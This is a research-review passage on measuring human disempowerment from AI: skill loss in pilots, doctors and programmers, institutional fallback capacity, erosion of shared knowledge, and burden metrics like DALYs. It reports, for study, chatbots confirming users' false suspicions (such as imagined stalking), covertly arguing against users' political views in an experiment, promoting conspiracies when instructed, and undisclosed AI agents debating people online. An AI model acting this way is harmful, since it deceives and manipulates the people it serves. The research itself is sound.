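The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such indicators don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who let AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost any influence, and may be building things they couldn't have built before. Similarly, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can help people who can't afford a professional and show them options they would otherwise have missed. A tenant who can't pay a lawyer and follows a chatbot's advice on fighting an eviction has gone from no AI use to complete reliance, but may well have gained influence over where they live.

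A high share of AI use is not enough to show disempowerment, but a low share does limit how much influence people could have lost by handing decisions to AI, because AI can't make decisions directly where nobody uses it. A low share doesn't limit losses through other routes, such as a government no longer needing its citizens' taxes.

Where the share is high, the post suggests combining it with interviews and with tests of whether people can predict what the system will do. In its example, an artist who can realise a particular vision with a tool is empowered, while one who keeps generating images until a good one appears is closer to a curator. A comment under the post compares AI with a piano, which lets people compose music they could never have produced by voice alone. Pianists know which note each key will play, which is largely why the piano empowers them.

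Researchers could test whether AI changes people's goals by asking them to write down what they want before they start. Suppose 200 people planning a kitchen each describe the result they want, and a coin toss decides who may use an AI designer. If the AI group's kitchens match their descriptions better, the tool has helped them get what they wanted. If the kitchens look better but match the descriptions less, AI has influenced the goals as well as the work. People might welcome that change, as they often do with a human designer, so researchers would also need to ask whether participants knew why their plans had changed and could have refused.

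Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Each may decide more accurately than before, but they also make the same mistakes at the same time, and the overall result for society can be worse. For example, a job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can try another, unless all the employers use the same screening system. Researchers couldn't detect this from each employer's adoption figures, so they would also have to record how many employers buy from the same supplier and how often their systems reject the same people.

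## Measuring whether people could take work back from AI

Adoption figures measure how much work people have handed to AI, but not whether they could do it again themselves. Two hospitals might both use AI to read every scan. The first still employs radiologists who can read scans alone, so it can stop using the AI. The second has let its radiologists go, or they have fallen out of practice, so it has to keep the AI even if the system becomes expensive or unreliable. The first hospital has more fallback capacity, the ability of people and institutions to do a task again if they lose the automated system.

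RAND researchers have called for benchmarks of reversibility. Fallback capacity, the ability of others to do the work if an AI system is withdrawn, is probably the easiest part of reversibility to test before a crisis. A government without that capacity will struggle to withdraw the system, and even with it, someone must have the authority and the will to switch the system off.

### Switching the AI off

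To measure fallback capacity, researchers remove the automation, test how well people do the task alone, and compare the result with a baseline. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines the change as

$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

where $K_0$ is a person's unaided ability before they start using AI and $K_1$ is their unaided ability after a period of use. If the benefits official's unaided accuracy fell from 90 claims in 100 to 75, $\Delta K$ would be −15, even if the office decided more claims correctly with AI than it had before.

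Most existing data can't show whether people could take work back from AI. Fan points out that usage records cover millions of conversations but contain only assisted work, while experiments test unaided ability in about a thousand people at most.

People's results with AI can also be a poor guide to how well they work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Their scores with AI overstated how well they did afterwards. In the last phase, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask for help, and weaker solvers may have asked more often, so a fair test needs a comparison group that differs only in its use of AI.

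### Airline pilots

Aviation researchers have studied this problem for longer than those in any other field. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which they trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. Hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had lasted well, but cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly. The rules on recent practice fit this pattern. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight if they carry no passengers, but the limit for flying by instruments is six months.

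Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a simulator and switched off different systems.

The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. Navigating without the flight computer, which none of the 16 ever practised, was much harder. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of failures. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off.

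The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because although all 16 remembered thorough navigation training, none had taken the same test earlier in their careers. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. The simulator copilot had been told not to point out mistakes, so a real crew might have caught some. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors, so some errors may have come from poor attention rather than forgotten skills.

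Later work casts some doubt on the idea that hand-eye skills last. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, which concluded that automation erodes pilots' fine-motor skills too.

### Doctors looking for growths in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off on others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

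Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate in unaided examinations was 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The decline could have several other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the extra workload could account for the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per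 examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Another result from the study also suggests something other than a simple loss of skill. In the three months after the change, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found without it. Either the doctors had become worse even with AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

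A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
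|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The differences between the first and last phases were not statistically significant, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were also learning on the job throughout, which could have hidden any harm from AI. The trial couldn't separate the two effects because it had no group that never used AI.

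The two studies also tested doctors at different times, the Polish doctors while they were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after AI is removed. If so, a hospital would do worse in the first days of an outage and then recover, and measuring its fallback capacity would require tests both in those first days and later.

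### Programmers

The 2026 experiments on programmers mostly test whether people learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz that everyone then took without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI system's work.

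Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But the developers chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more curious or more able. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it couldn't measure what they would remember months later.

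In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 students three programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and tested their recall immediately and again after 48 hours. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less, immediately (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). The gap hardly changed, so the ChatGPT group had learned less rather than forgotten faster. The test covered recall of the tasks and general concepts, but a student who remembers little about a program might still be able to write another one.

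Using AI doesn't always reduce people's ability to work without it. Fan reviews a trial with about a thousand school students in which an ordinary chatbot lowered later maths exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable loss. In another experiment, people with access to an AI assistant did better on a later unaided test than people without it. Researchers measuring fallback capacity therefore can't assume a fixed loss for every hour of AI use.

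These studies also show that it is becoming hard to find a baseline of people working without AI. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stronger warnings only reduced this to 25%, and the researchers eventually relied on screen recordings. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in Munich that started with 452 programming students but, after exclusions, analysed 275, who may not have been typical of the rest.

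### From people to institutions

An institution needs enough capable people in the right place at the right time. It can lose its fallback capacity even if every remaining employee is as skilled as ever, because some leave and nobody replaces them. Several indicators can track this, and each can mislead:

| Indicator | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | Who could do the work now | Certificates can outlast skills |
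| Training intake | Who could do it in ten years | Hiring also falls in recessions |
| Age profile | How soon experienced staff will retire | Staff look experienced when nobody new joins |
| Drill results | How much work people can do without AI | Staff prepare if they know the date |
| Time to restore service in an outage | How long users would have to wait | Outages are rare and differ from each other |

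Software development shows why counting the people qualified today isn't enough. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), employment of US developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers in the same firms has grown by 6 to 12%. These firms may have more experienced developers than ever who could take work back now, but fewer younger ones to eventually replace them. *Vibe Coding* (2026) warns that organisations that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. That is an extreme case, since hiring has fallen but not stopped, and part of the decline may be a return to normal after a peak in late 2022.

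Real outages can reveal capacity that staff records miss. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, the company ran some production lines by hand, and retired workers came back to help. A count of current employees would have left out these retirees, and it wouldn't have shown a decline if some of them became unable to help over the next ten years.

Drills can be held more regularly than outages occur. An organisation could switch off its AI system on a day staff don't know in advance, and record how much of the normal work they complete, how many errors they make and how long they take to reach a minimum level of service. But a drill in one office can make a country look better prepared than it is, because the office may borrow staff from neighbouring offices, which it couldn't do if the same supplier's system failed everywhere at once.

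### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a ministry uses AI to decide benefit claims. If the system fails, officials have to decide 1,000 urgent claims a day, and one official working alone can decide 10. The minimum staffing level is therefore 100 capable officials. The ministry employs 150 trained officials, but they no longer practise, and it has stopped recruiting.

Its fallback capacity after $t$ months is

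$$C(t) = N(t) \times R(t)$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of trained officials, and $R(t)$, the skill-retention curve, is the share of them who can still pass a test of unaided work. Suppose 5% of officials leave each year and retention falls by about 2% a month, so that $R(t) = e^{-0.02t}$.

| Months without practice | Trained officials | Share who can still pass | Capable officials |
|---|---|---|---|
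| 0 | 150 | 100% | 150 |
| 12 | 143 | 79% | 112 |
| 17 | 140 | 71% | 99 |
| 24 | 136 | 62% | 84 |
| 36 | 129 | 49% | 63 |

The ministry falls below its minimum after about 17 months, when it still has 140 trained officials on its payroll. If everyone took a refresher course every six months, at least 89% would always be able to pass, and the ministry would stay above the minimum for almost six years. After that, only recruitment would help, because too many people would have left.

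The ministry also has to know how long claimants can wait. Suppose they can manage for four weeks before they start losing their homes, a refresher course takes two weeks, and training a new official takes 18 months. Without regular practice, after month 17 the ministry couldn't take over immediately, but it could still recover in time by retraining its own staff. After about eight years, it would have fewer than 100 trained officials, and recovery would take 18 months instead of two weeks. That is the closest thing to a point of no return in this example, although the ministry could postpone it by bringing back retired officials.

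This depends heavily on the assumption that two weeks of retraining is enough for someone who hasn't decided a claim alone for years. The ministry could test this assumption, and measure the whole retention curve, by randomly assigning officials to go 3, 6, 12 or 24 months without practice. Each interval would need different officials, because taking the test is itself practice.

### What is known about real retention curves

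Park and colleagues estimate rates of forgetting from published studies. If people lose a fraction $d$ of their ability over a period $t$, the rate is

$$\beta = -\frac{\ln(1-d)}{t}$$

The estimated rates of skill loss are 2% a week for the Polish doctors and 0.2% a month for airline pilots. Each rate comes from a single observed decline, so it can't show whether skills keep falling or level off. At 2% a week, the doctors would lose about 65% of their ability to find adenomas within a year, and the Norwegian trial found no loss close to that size. The pilots' rate treats a 38% failure rate on one task as a 38% loss of skill. That figure matches the six out of 16 pilots who flew the wrong heading, but nobody knows how many of them would have passed 20 years earlier.

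Park and colleagues also model how skills return. In their model, people learn a skill faster if they already have some of it, so a society that has lost almost all of a skill recovers it extremely slowly. They conclude that a decade of delegation could take centuries to undo. This seems far too pessimistic for any skill that some people can still teach. Children who start school unable to read learn within a few years because their teachers can read. The conclusion would be more plausible if the last teachers had died and left poor records, so the number of people able to teach a skill should be a separate indicator.

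The model suggests that regular practice helps people keep their skills. In a simulation with very capable AI, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without it left them with a skill level of 0.31 instead of 0.16, on a scale where 1 is full ability. That is 92% more skill, but still far below full ability. The model also shows skill collapsing suddenly above a certain level of AI capability, which Park and colleagues describe as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

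### Lost skills that don't matter

People can lose skills without losing influence. Sailors used to find their position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars above the horizon. GPS is easier and more accurate, and most people who use it have lost nothing they would want back. Few people now know how to shoe horses or do long calculations by hand. If every lost skill counted as a loss of influence, people would have been losing influence for centuries while gaining control over much of their lives.

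This is a good objection to adding up lost skills, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone who has lost a skill. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because enemies could jam or hack GPS. A driver who loses the signal can follow road signs, but a warship's crew in mid-ocean may need to know its position within hours, and learning to navigate by the stars takes much longer.

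The same comparison works as a general test. A skill matters for fallback if, without it, people would take longer to restore the service than they could safely go without the service. For the driver, restoring the service takes minutes and little depends on it. For the ministry, training new officials takes 18 months but claimants can wait only four weeks, so the officials' skills matter. Any backup that would survive the same failure counts towards restoring the service, whether it is a person, a paper map or another machine.

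A skill also matters if people need it to tell whether the system is working. A sailor can check GPS against a lighthouse or the depth of the water without knowing how to navigate by the stars. An official who can no longer judge a claim has no similar way to check an AI system that decides claims, and may not realise there is a reason to switch it off. By this test, some skills would be worth keeping even if the AI system never broke down.

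A backup machine can protect against breakdowns without giving people back their influence. The European Union built its own satellite system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on one run by the US military. A ministry could similarly keep a second AI supplier in reserve so that claimants would still be paid if the first one failed. But to have people decide the claims again, the ministry would still need 100 capable officials.

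## Measuring damage to shared knowledge and judgement

A whole society could lose the ability to judge questions about medicine, prices or elections, like the official who can no longer judge a benefit claim. People would then struggle to notice that anything had declined. "Epistemic degradation" covers three declines, and each needs its own measure.

Suppose a town is arguing about whether its tap water contains too much lead. Researchers could measure:

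- the accuracy of individual beliefs, by asking residents how much lead the water contains and comparing their answers with a laboratory test;
- the stock of shared knowledge, by checking whether the town still has its test records, a working laboratory and people who understand both;
- agreement on how to settle disputes, by asking people on both sides, before anyone tests the water, whose result they would accept.

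One of these can improve while another gets worse. If all residents ask a chatbot that repeats last year's correct result, their beliefs are accurate, but the laboratory may close because nobody uses it. When the pipes corrode, the chatbot's answer will be out of date and everyone will be wrong. If some residents trust one laboratory and others trust its rival, the town may have plenty of knowledge but no way to settle their disagreement.

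### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

The company Anthropic has unusually detailed data on how AI might distort individual beliefs, because it can analyse people's conversations with its model Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for three kinds of distortion:

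- reality distortion, where the AI could lead a user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them;
- value judgement distortion, where a user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether they are a good person;
- action distortion, where a user lets the AI make choices that depend on personal values, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote word for word.

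A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

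About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of conversations on health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate depends on what people use Claude for. If programmers moved to another product, it would rise even if the remaining conversations stayed the same.

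The AI seldom invented facts. More often it agreed with something the user already suspected, and the user built on that agreement. In some conversations it treated glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was stalking the user. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways they appeared to regret, such as sending a message the AI wrote. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

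Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so for the trend Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers considered several explanations and could not settle on one:

- Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise took several months instead of coming all at once.
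- Users discussed more high-risk topics, but the rates also rose within those topics.
- Users showed more signs of vulnerability, perhaps because they had become more willing to talk about their problems, or because different people were giving ratings.
- Better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of what is left.

The last explanation could produce a large rise on its own. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 20 with distortion and 500 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model ends those complaints, 500 rated conversations remain, 20 of them with distortion, and the rate doubles from 2% to 4% with no additional cases.

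User satisfaction would be a poor substitute for these ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and so did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that tracked only approval could see its figures improve while its users' beliefs became less accurate.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what users would have believed without Claude. A friend or an online forum might have confirmed the same suspicions.

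### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Experiments can provide the missing comparison, and they show that AI can make beliefs more or less accurate, depending partly on its instructions. In an experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave people relevant facts, with no instruction to persuade them, reduced their belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI models told to argue for a conspiracy could substantially raise belief in it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the damage.

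AI is also more persuasive than human experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their topics and practised for hours. The AI and the experts were trying to change people's minds in these conversations, whereas in ordinary use people ask chatbots about things like recipes or spreadsheets, and politics comes up only occasionally.

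Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

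Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Their conclusion fits Tadepalli's (2026) argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology.

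How far the result applies to slower effects depends on how long small shifts last. If they lasted forever, 1 point in eight weeks would become about 6.5 points in a year. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that only 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. If 40% of the accumulated effect survived each month and the chatbot kept adding the same amount, the total would level off at about 1.2 points.

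A 1-point effect could still decide a close election if a widely used chatbot pushed everyone the same way. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents would partly cancel out.

The experiment provides little evidence about slow effects that don't involve persuasion. All three groups used a chatbot, so comparing them can't show how using one affects people's judgement. Eight weeks is also too short to see whether people stop checking facts or lose the habit of reading about politics. A yes-or-no question can also miss some changes in opinion. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

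### How accurate AI could erode shared knowledge

A society could also lose knowledge without anyone believing anything false. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describe how this could happen even if AI gives excellent advice. Their model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. It works like this:

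1. A good decision needs both kinds of knowledge. Knowing a patient's symptoms is no use to someone who knows nothing about diseases.
2. People who work out their own case also add a little to general knowledge. A programmer who fixes a rare bug, for example, may post the solution online.
3. AI gives people accurate advice about their own case, so working it out for themselves brings less benefit and they put in less effort.
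4. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. With less new learning to replace what is lost, the stock shrinks.
5. With less general knowledge, working out one's own case brings even less benefit, so effort falls again.

Nobody has a strong reason to stop this, because each person's contribution in step 2 is tiny and mostly helps others. The stock of general knowledge changes according to

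$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + L_t} + \Sigma^2$$

where $X_t$ is the stock now, $L_t$ is the new learning that everyone's effort adds, and $\Sigma^2$ describes how fast the world changes.

Whether the stock can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when it brings less benefit. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in the benefit reduces effort by about 2%. In the model, collapse can become a trap only if the elasticity is above 4. When the stock is already small, halving it cuts the learning needed to maintain it to about a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only by half, so people learn more than is needed and the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth and the stock keeps shrinking.

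This table uses a simplified version of the model, with an elasticity of 6 and otherwise invented numbers:

| Stock of general knowledge | Learning needed to maintain it | Learning with fairly accurate AI | Learning with very accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 26 | 24 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 121 | 91 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 430 | 322 |

With fairly accurate AI, a community with a knowledge stock of 1,000 learns more than it needs to maintain that stock, so the stock grows. A stock of 2,000 shrinks, so both communities settle between 1,000 and 2,000. A community that starts at 500 learns too little to maintain its stock and slides towards zero, so the tipping point lies between 500 and 1,000. With very accurate AI, communities learn too little whatever their stock, and they all end up at zero.

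Better advice from AI may improve people's decisions at first, while the stock of knowledge is already shrinking. Acemoglu and colleagues find that total welfare rises with AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. Tracking only correct diagnoses or good investments could therefore give false reassurance, so researchers would also have to track how much new learning people add. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper describes a policy of pausing agentic AI until knowledge has recovered past the tipping point and then capping its accuracy. Carrying out this policy would require knowing where the tipping point is.

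The biggest gap in the argument is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Kallel points out that the paper does not estimate it and that it probably differs between fields. Doctors, for example, have to train for years no matter what AI can do, so their effort may hardly change. The main model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although it already helps scientists design new proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI does generate some knowledge, a collapse shrinks the stock of general knowledge but does not eliminate it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its results about stability.

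The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive at best. Questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to similar websites and regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, so a general decline in programming is an unlikely cause. But programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats or company wikis, as Kallel notes, and some of that knowledge may still spread. Counting posts can't show whether knowledge has been lost or has moved elsewhere.

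In an experiment reported in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The advice changed how people's expectations affected their spending, but their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. Five minutes is very little time to learn economics, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI replaced any learning.

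The number of independent sources may matter as well as the amount of knowledge. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models systems that gather people's beliefs and pass them on. In the model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one area. Researchers could therefore also track how many separate sources people's answers come from.

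### Agreement on who decides

People who disagree about the facts can still settle the matter if they accept the same court, laboratory or election count. Surveys often ask how much people trust such institutions, but the average doesn't show whether people on opposing sides trust the same ones. Suppose half of a town thinks the water is safe and half thinks it isn't. If 55% of each side would accept the state laboratory's result, a randomly chosen pair of opponents would both accept it about 30% of the time. If everyone on one side would accept it but only 10% on the other, the average is still 55%, but the chance that both opponents would accept it falls to 10%. Researchers should therefore report the share of opposing pairs who would accept the same institution's result.

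They would also need to ask before anyone knows the result and then check whether people kept their word, because people can easily promise to accept a test they expect to win.

Chatbots could raise or lower this measure. If people on both sides ask a chatbot that tends to agree with its users, each side may become more certain and less willing to accept another judge. If they all trust the same chatbot, agreement will be very high, but one company's mistake could mislead the whole town. A high score is a good sign only if the judge is reliable and people can still challenge it.

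### When the instruments change too

Surveys of knowledge and judgement can miss a decline because they rely on people whose own knowledge and judgement may be declining. Respondents may ask a chatbot for the answers. Researchers who classify the responses may rely on AI or gradually change their standards, a problem that also affects expert ratings of democracy. If AI tools do the rating, they change whenever a company updates them. In the Claude study, one version of Claude judged conversations with other versions.

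Suppose people answer 60% of the questions in an online knowledge test correctly without help. Five years later, they would get only 50% right on their own, but 30% of them now ask a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. The average score is 63.5%, so a 10-point decline in unaided scores looks like a 3.5-point improvement.

The simplest safeguard is to ask the same questions in the same words every year. This prevents the kind of break that new wording caused in the US Census Bureau's figures on AI use. But some questions go out of date, and others leak onto the internet, where AI models learn the answers. Researchers can keep some questions secret and replace a few each year, so that old and new ones overlap. But questions don't stay secret once respondents can paste them into a chatbot.

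Researchers can check whether raters' standards have changed by saving a set of rated conversations and having each new team rate them again without seeing the old ratings. If the new team calls fewer of them severe, the standard has changed. Researchers can also save an AI model and use it unchanged as the rater every year. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, but anyone repeating their study in ten years would also need Claude Opus 4.5 to get comparable ratings. A saved model's training data doesn't cover later events, so it may mark a true belief about them as a delusion. It may also miss new kinds of distortion. Rating the old conversations again would not reveal either error, because the model's ratings of them would stay the same.

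Forecasts avoid the need for a rater, because events decide who was right. Researchers ask people for the probability $p$ of an event, wait, and record the outcome $o$ as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of

$$(p - o)^2$$

so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Scores also depend on how predictable the year was, so researchers should compare them with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change. Forecasts work only for questions with clear answers, and they can't test whether someone understands a disease or makes fair judgements. They also rely on agreement about who decides. If half a country rejects the official election result, the two halves will score the same forecast differently.

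All of these methods need respondents who answer the questions themselves. Researchers can look for text that appeared too quickly or was pasted in, hide instructions in a question that only an AI would follow, or run software that estimates whether AI wrote an answer. This software sometimes flags honest people's answers, and AI agents can learn to type at a human pace. Online discussions are no safer as a source of opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed a discontinued field experiment in which undisclosed AI agents argued with people on a public forum. Testing people in a supervised room without phones is more reliable, but it costs more, and the people who agree to come may not be typical.

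No check can remove influence that people have already absorbed. Someone who learned an argument from a chatbot last month and repeats it from memory in a survey is answering honestly. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that researchers who filter out AI-written text, or collect fresh answers from people, are assuming that AI has not yet shaped everyone's behaviour. Old surveys can show what people thought before chatbots, but researchers can't go back and ask new questions.

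The supervised test is still worth running alongside the online one. In the example, the online score would rise from 60% to 63.5% while the supervised score fell from 60% to 50%. The falling supervised score would show the decline that the online test did not show, and the growing gap between the scores would show that people were relying on outside help.

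## Adding up many small harms

A chatbot that makes someone anxious for a few weeks has not damaged society's knowledge, and nobody is likely to report the case as an incident. If the same thing happens to millions of people, the total harm could still be large. Public health researchers often face this problem. Polluted air, for example, harms most people slightly but reaches almost everyone. Researchers convert such harms into one unit and add them up to get a cumulative burden.

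### Healthy years lost

The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy life. The first Global Burden of Disease study introduced it in the 1990s to compare more than 100 diseases and injuries. A disease's DALYs are the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live in worse health:

$$\text{DALYs} = (N \times L) + (I \times w \times D)$$

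Here $N$ is the number of deaths, $L$ is the number of years each person would otherwise have lived, $I$ is the number of new cases, $D$ is how many years the illness lasts, and $w$ is the disability weight, which runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

Suppose a disease kills 100 people who would each have lived another 40 years, which is a loss of 4,000 years of life. It also makes 10,000 people ill for six months. If the illness has a disability weight of 0.2, this adds the equivalent of 1,000 lost years, for a total burden of 5,000 DALYs.

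Researchers now get the weights mainly from surveys that describe two people and ask which one is healthier. Slightly blurred distance vision has a weight of 0.003, and mild depression 0.145. The weights depend on value judgments as well as facts, and so do other parts of the method. Early versions discounted future years by 3% a year, so a death that took away 40 years of life counted as only 23. That rule would cut the burden in the example from 5,000 to about 3,300 for the same deaths and illnesses.

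### The share due to one cause

A disease usually has several causes, so researchers also estimate how much of its burden each one explains. The attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have happened without a particular exposure. If $p$ is the share of people exposed and $RR$ is the relative risk (the risk of exposed people divided by that of unexposed people), the fraction is

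$$\text{AF} = \frac{p\,(RR-1)}{1 + p\,(RR-1)}$$

The numerator is the extra risk averaged over the population, and the denominator is the population's total risk, with the risk of an unexposed person set to 1. If 20% of people are exposed and exposure raises their risk by 10%, the fraction is 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. For a disease that causes 10 million DALYs a year, this amounts to nearly 200,000 lost years of healthy life, although doctors could not tell which patients fell ill because of the exposure.

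The total can depend heavily on the curve that links exposure to risk. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of five curves for fine-particle air pollution in the Nordic countries. With the same pollution and health data, the estimated deaths ranged from 1,800 to 18,000. Much of the gap depended on whether the curves assumed a safe level of exposure, because Nordic air is fairly clean and many people breathe concentrations near that level.

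### Tiny doses of radiation

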